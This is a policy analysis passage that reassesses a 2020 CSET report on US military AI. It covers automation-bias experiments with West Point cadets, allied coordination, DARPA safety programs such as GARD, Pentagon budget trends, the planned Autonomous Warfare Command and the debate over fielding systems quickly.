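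In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, and the civilians 9 percent. After accounting for practice scores, knowledge of AI, trust in AI, age and sex, the researchers estimated the chance of following wrong advice at 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often for an adviser with extensive testing and training as for one still in testing, while the civilians switched at nearly the same rate for both.

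Both groups appeared equally averse to algorithms. The cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures are probably too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds had AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who identified the plane correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as averse. The result on automation bias doesn't have this problem, because a person can switch to a wrong answer only from a right one.

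The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but so may other differences between the groups. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, and West Point selects its students. No lives depended on the test answers, whereas the Patriot crews had to decide in a war, in an organization that encouraged them to trust the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that procedures that call for soldiers to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants could cause harm even if the soldiers are not biased.

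### Can allies keep up?

Allied forces need a shared picture of the battlefield most when they fight in the same area. If each ally has its own sector, liaison officers can do much of the coordinating. One DARPA project tried to let American and allied troops share information securely on handheld devices, without the usual cost and complexity. But a shared network also gives an enemy more to steal or manipulate.

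The speed AI offers is harder for allies to share. Konaev and colleagues cite Erik Lin-Greenberg's 2020 article *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* on how AI affects decisions in alliances. Allies usually reach decisions through long negotiations and compromise, while AI shortens the time available. If American software finds a target that will be gone in ten minutes, the US may not have time to consult other governments. Allies could agree on rules in advance, but they would then approve some strikes without knowing the circumstances.

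Unequal equipment causes a similar problem on the battlefield. If some forces can't keep pace, commanders may have to divide the mission according to what each ally can do, which could make the coalition less effective and raise its costs and risks. An ally that can't repair or replace its equipment may also suffer more casualties and become less willing to stay in the fight.

Konaev and colleagues added that commanders from some countries might be more reluctant to use AI. They cited a 2018 Ipsos poll that asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence". The share who agreed was 21 percent in Germany and Canada, 23 percent in Britain and France, 25 percent in the United States, 40 percent in Italy and 43 percent in Turkey.

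This is weak evidence about commanders, because the question covered AI of every kind, while officers would be judging a particular system after training with it. General attitudes can also be a poor guide to behavior. The West Point cadets were more excited about AI than civilians of the same age but less likely to follow its bad advice. Even if officers shared the views of their publics, those from Germany, France and Britain would differ little from Americans, since the figures for all three countries are within four points of the American one.

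Some more direct evidence comes from Lushenko, Miron and colleagues (2025), who found that senior British officers consider largely the same factors as American ones when they judge military AI. This gives little reason to expect a deep cultural divide, though it doesn't show that the two groups would trust the same system equally.

### Logistics first?

Konaev and colleagues advised the United States and its allies to begin with logistics. The logistics technology was relatively safe and increasingly available, and allies with small defense industries could adapt commercial products at lower cost. A wrong prediction about a spare part also usually does less harm than one about a target, and mechanics can check it before anyone gets hurt.

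Several allies already planned to use autonomy and AI for logistics and maintenance. In 2019 Britain set aside £66 million for army robotics, including self-driving supply vehicles. France made logistics a priority in its military AI strategy, and the German Army wanted software to predict when equipment would need maintenance. The main obstacle was data. RAND found that the Pentagon often lacked the data it needed, or couldn't trace, understand or combine what it had. An ally would have to solve the same problem with its own maintenance records before it could use American software well.

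Since then, militaries have also moved quickly on AI for command and targeting, which Konaev and colleagues treated as a longer-term goal. Kahn and colleagues note that Ukraine uses systems such as Delta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. In 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the command that plans and carries out the alliance's military operations.

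Maven could help NATO's headquarters build the shared picture that Konaev and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't give smaller allies more trucks, spare parts or ammunition. If NATO can choose targets faster than some of its members can resupply their troops, the gap in endurance between allies may matter more than it did in 2020.

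## Was the report right about which risks come first?

In 2020, Konaev and colleagues expected the first problems with military AI to be failed projects and soldiers misusing working systems. They thought the dangers of unreliable AI in combat would come later. The early problems did appear, but the US military also started using AI in combat sooner than they expected, so it now faces both kinds of risk.

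### Failure and misuse before unreliable AI

The authors thought many of the projects in the budget books would never be finished. They expected others to succeed in trials but fail to spread through the military, or to reach units that rarely used them. They wanted policymakers to be skeptical of promises and to tolerate some technical failure.

The Strategic Assessment also raises the concern that an overenthusiastic commander might use a system before it can cope with a complicated situation, with operators who don't know how it could fail. Its example is the decoy boat in the South China Sea.

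CSET's Strategic Assessment studied three American aims and argued that unreliable AI would harm all of them in the long term. Miscalculation would weaken deterrence, targeting software that can't keep up with the battlefield would reduce military effectiveness, and allies' doubts about security would hinder cooperation.

The report's advice followed from this order of risks. It put logistics first because the technology was closer to ready and relatively safe. It recommended that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center help the services train units on how their systems could fail, and that research centers working for the Pentagon run wargames about near-term AI and the people using it. It also asked researchers to be more open about how uncertain progress was, especially on ground combat vehicles and undersea drones. Because reliability takes years to build, the report called for safety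 work to start immediately and cover every stage, from design and data to testing and monitoring in use.

The line between short-term and long-term risks is blurry. An operator who doesn't know how a system fails is dangerous mainly because the system does fail, so training and more reliable software would prevent some of the same accidents. The report's timing of the risks also depended on the assumption that AI for combat operations was still some way off. Maven's reported role in the war against Iran suggests that combat use came sooner.

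### Did most research programs ignore safety?

The authors read the program descriptions by hand, looking for qualities such as explainability, traceability and robustness (an AI system's ability to keep working under new conditions or deliberate attack). They concluded that most of the descriptions didn't mention safety or security.

Konaev and colleagues gave no count of relevant programs. They explained that words such as "robust" and "security" are so common in military writing that a keyword search would find many irrelevant ones. They showed their analysis to experts, including some in the Pentagon, who largely agreed with it, but they did not say how many experts they asked.

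A keyword search could still have helped, because irrelevant matches, such as unrelated uses of "robust", only make the count too high. The earlier searches had marked 878 components as related to autonomy, AI or both. If fewer than half of these contained any safety word, the claim would hold. Otherwise, two people could have read a random sample and compared their judgments. Without a number, there is no baseline for judging whether the Pentagon has improved since 2020.

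It also isn't clear that every program needs its own safety research. A few programs could build safety tools for the others, and most program descriptions would then leave out safety even though no one was neglecting it. The authors named DARPA as the leader in making AI safe and secure, and three DARPA programs show what shared research can do.

### Three DARPA programs

Engineers usually establish that a machine is safe before anyone uses it, and assume it won't change afterwards. That assumption is wrong for a machine that keeps learning. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* describes a program to solve this problem, in which engineers would provisionally establish that a design was safe, then keep checking and updating that judgment as the machine and its surroundings changed. The program focused on military vehicles and made its tools public. It is close to what CSET wanted, since it covers both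 design and use.

Explainable AI, a four-year program that began in 2017, tried to make AI systems give reasons their users could understand. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that eleven teams built the systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. The work was meant for two kinds of user: an intelligence analyst deciding which of the software's suggestions to pursue, and an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

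The test plan compared four conditions: users would get full explanations, partial explanations or none from an explainable system, or would work with a standard system that couldn't produce them. Researchers would then measure how well users understood the system, how well they did the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. The program was therefore also research on trust, the other subject that, according to the CSET report, the Pentagon was neglecting.

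The third program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), dealt with deliberate attempts to fool AI systems. For example, a specially designed sticker might make image-recognition software mistake a tank for a school bus. Most defenses worked only against particular attacks. DARPA's *GARD* describes a search for defenses against broad categories of attack and a public testbed for comparing them.

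DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office by March 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and, because the program was ending, nothing for fiscal 2025. It did request $310 million that year for AI Forward, a broader DARPA effort on trustworthy AI.

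Given these programs, the safety gap seems smaller than it would from a count of descriptions alone. But a general tool protects a weapon only if someone applies it to that weapon and tests the result in realistic conditions. CSET's concern about the other programs is therefore still partly justified.

### What happened to the advice

The Pentagon merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, less than two years after the CSET report. The new office could take over the training the report recommended, but like its predecessor, it exists to speed up the use of AI, so it may not be the best office to warn soldiers about the risks.

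The January 2023 revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive is closer to the report's advice. Developers have to test these weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials have to review most of them before development and again before use. Much of this was already in the 2012 version, but the revision added a requirement to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and traceability. Software that suggests targets to a human doesn't need the senior review, even though a bad suggestion can also lead to a mistaken strike.

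In May 2025, however, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. The office oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports the results to Congress. Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The armed services still run the tests, but the office has fewer people to check them independently.

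In his January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than using AI that doesn't behave exactly as intended, and he set up a board to remove internal rules that hold projects back. CSET's Strategic Assessment had warned of both delay and haste, but it argued for building in reliability before AI reached combat.

None of this is evidence that the CSET report influenced the Pentagon. The 2023 directive, for example, updated a policy that was already ten years old.

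### Why the budget figures don't match

The Pentagon requested $1.7 billion for autonomy and $0.8 billion for AI for fiscal 2021. For fiscal 2026, it requested $13.4 billion for autonomy, almost eight times as much. But the budget lines cover different things, so research on autonomy didn't necessarily grow by that much.

| Fiscal year | Amount (US$ billions) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
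| 2020 | 3.7 | Budget for uncrewed and autonomous systems, including armed drone boats and supply vehicles |
| 2021 | 1.7 | Request for autonomy, described as faster maneuver, lethality and human-machine teaming |
| 2026 | 13.4 | Request for autonomy and autonomous systems, mostly uncrewed aircraft |
| 2027 | 50 | Extra money that Hegseth sought for autonomous and robotic systems |
| 2027 | 6.2 | Senate committee's draft funding for drones and defenses against drones |

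Between the first two rows, the figure fell by more than half in one year, but its description also changed, so the drop may not mean that the Pentagon cut that much work. The 2026 figure included about $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. Buying aircraft costs far more than researching the software that flies them, and CSET's own estimates for fiscal 2018 to 2020 left out purchases. The increase is good evidence that the Pentagon wants more drones, but little evidence of how much it spends on reliable AI.

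Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that Hegseth wanted $50 billion for fiscal 2027 through reconciliation. Reconciliation lets the Senate pass some budget measures with a simple majority, outside the regular annual spending bills. In June, Novelly (2026) had already reported in *‘A terrible risk’* that senators who write those spending bills were casting doubt on another defense reconciliation bill.

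The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was considering giving up some traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation failed. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, quotes him asking how many "exquisite weapons" the Pentagon would give up for cheap autonomous ones.

Congress has moved slowly. McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026) reports that three of the four House and Senate committees had marked up the Pentagon's plans by August. The fiscal year began on October 1, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft in mid-November.

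The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill summary, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them. This includes an additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, which works on autonomous systems across the military, and an additional $2 billion for a counter-drone task force. The total is about an eighth of what Hegseth sought, although the two figures don't cover the same things.

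The Senate Appropriations Committee agrees that the military needs more drones but objects to paying for them with one-time money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee argues that companies need steady funding before they will invest in research and production. It adds that the Pentagon had committed only half of its last reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. A large one-time sum might therefore not produce drones as quickly as Hegseth hopes.

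### A new command with uncertain funding

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed a robot warfare command led by a four-star general (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. According to Vincent (2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), it would have some of the powers of an armed service and would both buy and use drones.

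Owen West, on leave as head of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior Navy SEAL, are leading preparations for the Autonomous Warfare Command. Under their plan of November 30, they want to send President Donald Trump a choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command begin operating by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

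A new command of this kind needs legislation. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers if Congress didn't act, but that wouldn't provide new money. Myers (2026) writes in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* that the start-up funds are supposed to come from a reconciliation bill that may not pass.

The plan could reduce the risk from inexperienced users described in the CSET report, because the services are to create career fields for robotics. People who spend years working with these machines should know the machines' limits better than soldiers who get a drone shortly before a mission, provided that their training covers how the machines fail. The main deadlines Vincent describes are for staffing, legal powers and the commander. None is for testing or safety standards, though a one-page plan for a headquarters might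 leave those out anyway.

### Did projects stall?

The Replicator program supports the report's prediction that some projects would fail to scale. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the end of that period, it had reportedly fielded hundreds.

Replicator is an imperfect test because it was meant to buy systems that were nearly ready, while the report studied early research. That arguably makes the shortfall more telling, since much of the technical work was already done. But the target was very ambitious, and Replicator still delivered hundreds of drones in two years, so it wasn't a failure.

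Navy trials of drone boats had more basic problems. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one boat stalled during a test off California and another crashed into it. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Reuters attributed the incidents to a mix of software failures and human error, which is close to the combination of immature technology and inexperienced users that CSET expected.

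These cases got attention because something went wrong, so they can't show how often projects fail. A better test would be to follow the 878 components and count how many led to something troops use. GARD finished and passed on its tools, but that doesn't show whether anyone used them to protect a weapon.

### The case for moving faster

Supporters of rapid fielding think that waiting for reliable systems is the bigger risk, because an enemy that already has large numbers of cheap drones won't wait for the Pentagon to finish its research. Hegseth argued in September 2026 that Ukraine's success came more from its ability to adapt than from any one type of drone. He wants soldiers, engineers and companies to improve their systems together through repeated use.

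The Senate Appropriations Committee is more cautious about funding, but it also criticized the military for being slow to buy new technology and to apply lessons from recent wars.

The military can learn things from using a system that it can't learn from research. An engineer may not foresee how an enemy will jam a drone, or what a tired soldier will do when the screen freezes. Soldiers who regularly use a system will also see it fail, which is one way to gain the understanding of its limits that the CSET report calls for. If a drone is cheap and has nobody aboard, the military can accept losing some while it learns.

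Learning by trial and error works best when failures are common, do little harm and are easy to notice. A supply drone crash meets all three conditions. But when a target recommendation is mistaken, the people who approved the strike might never find out. Some failures are also too harmful to learn from this way, such as the Patriot shootdowns in 2003 or an automated attack that starts a war.

Ukraine also gets feedback from combat every day, while American forces preparing for a possible war with China don't. If China found a way to fool American drones, it would have good reason to keep the method secret until the fighting started.
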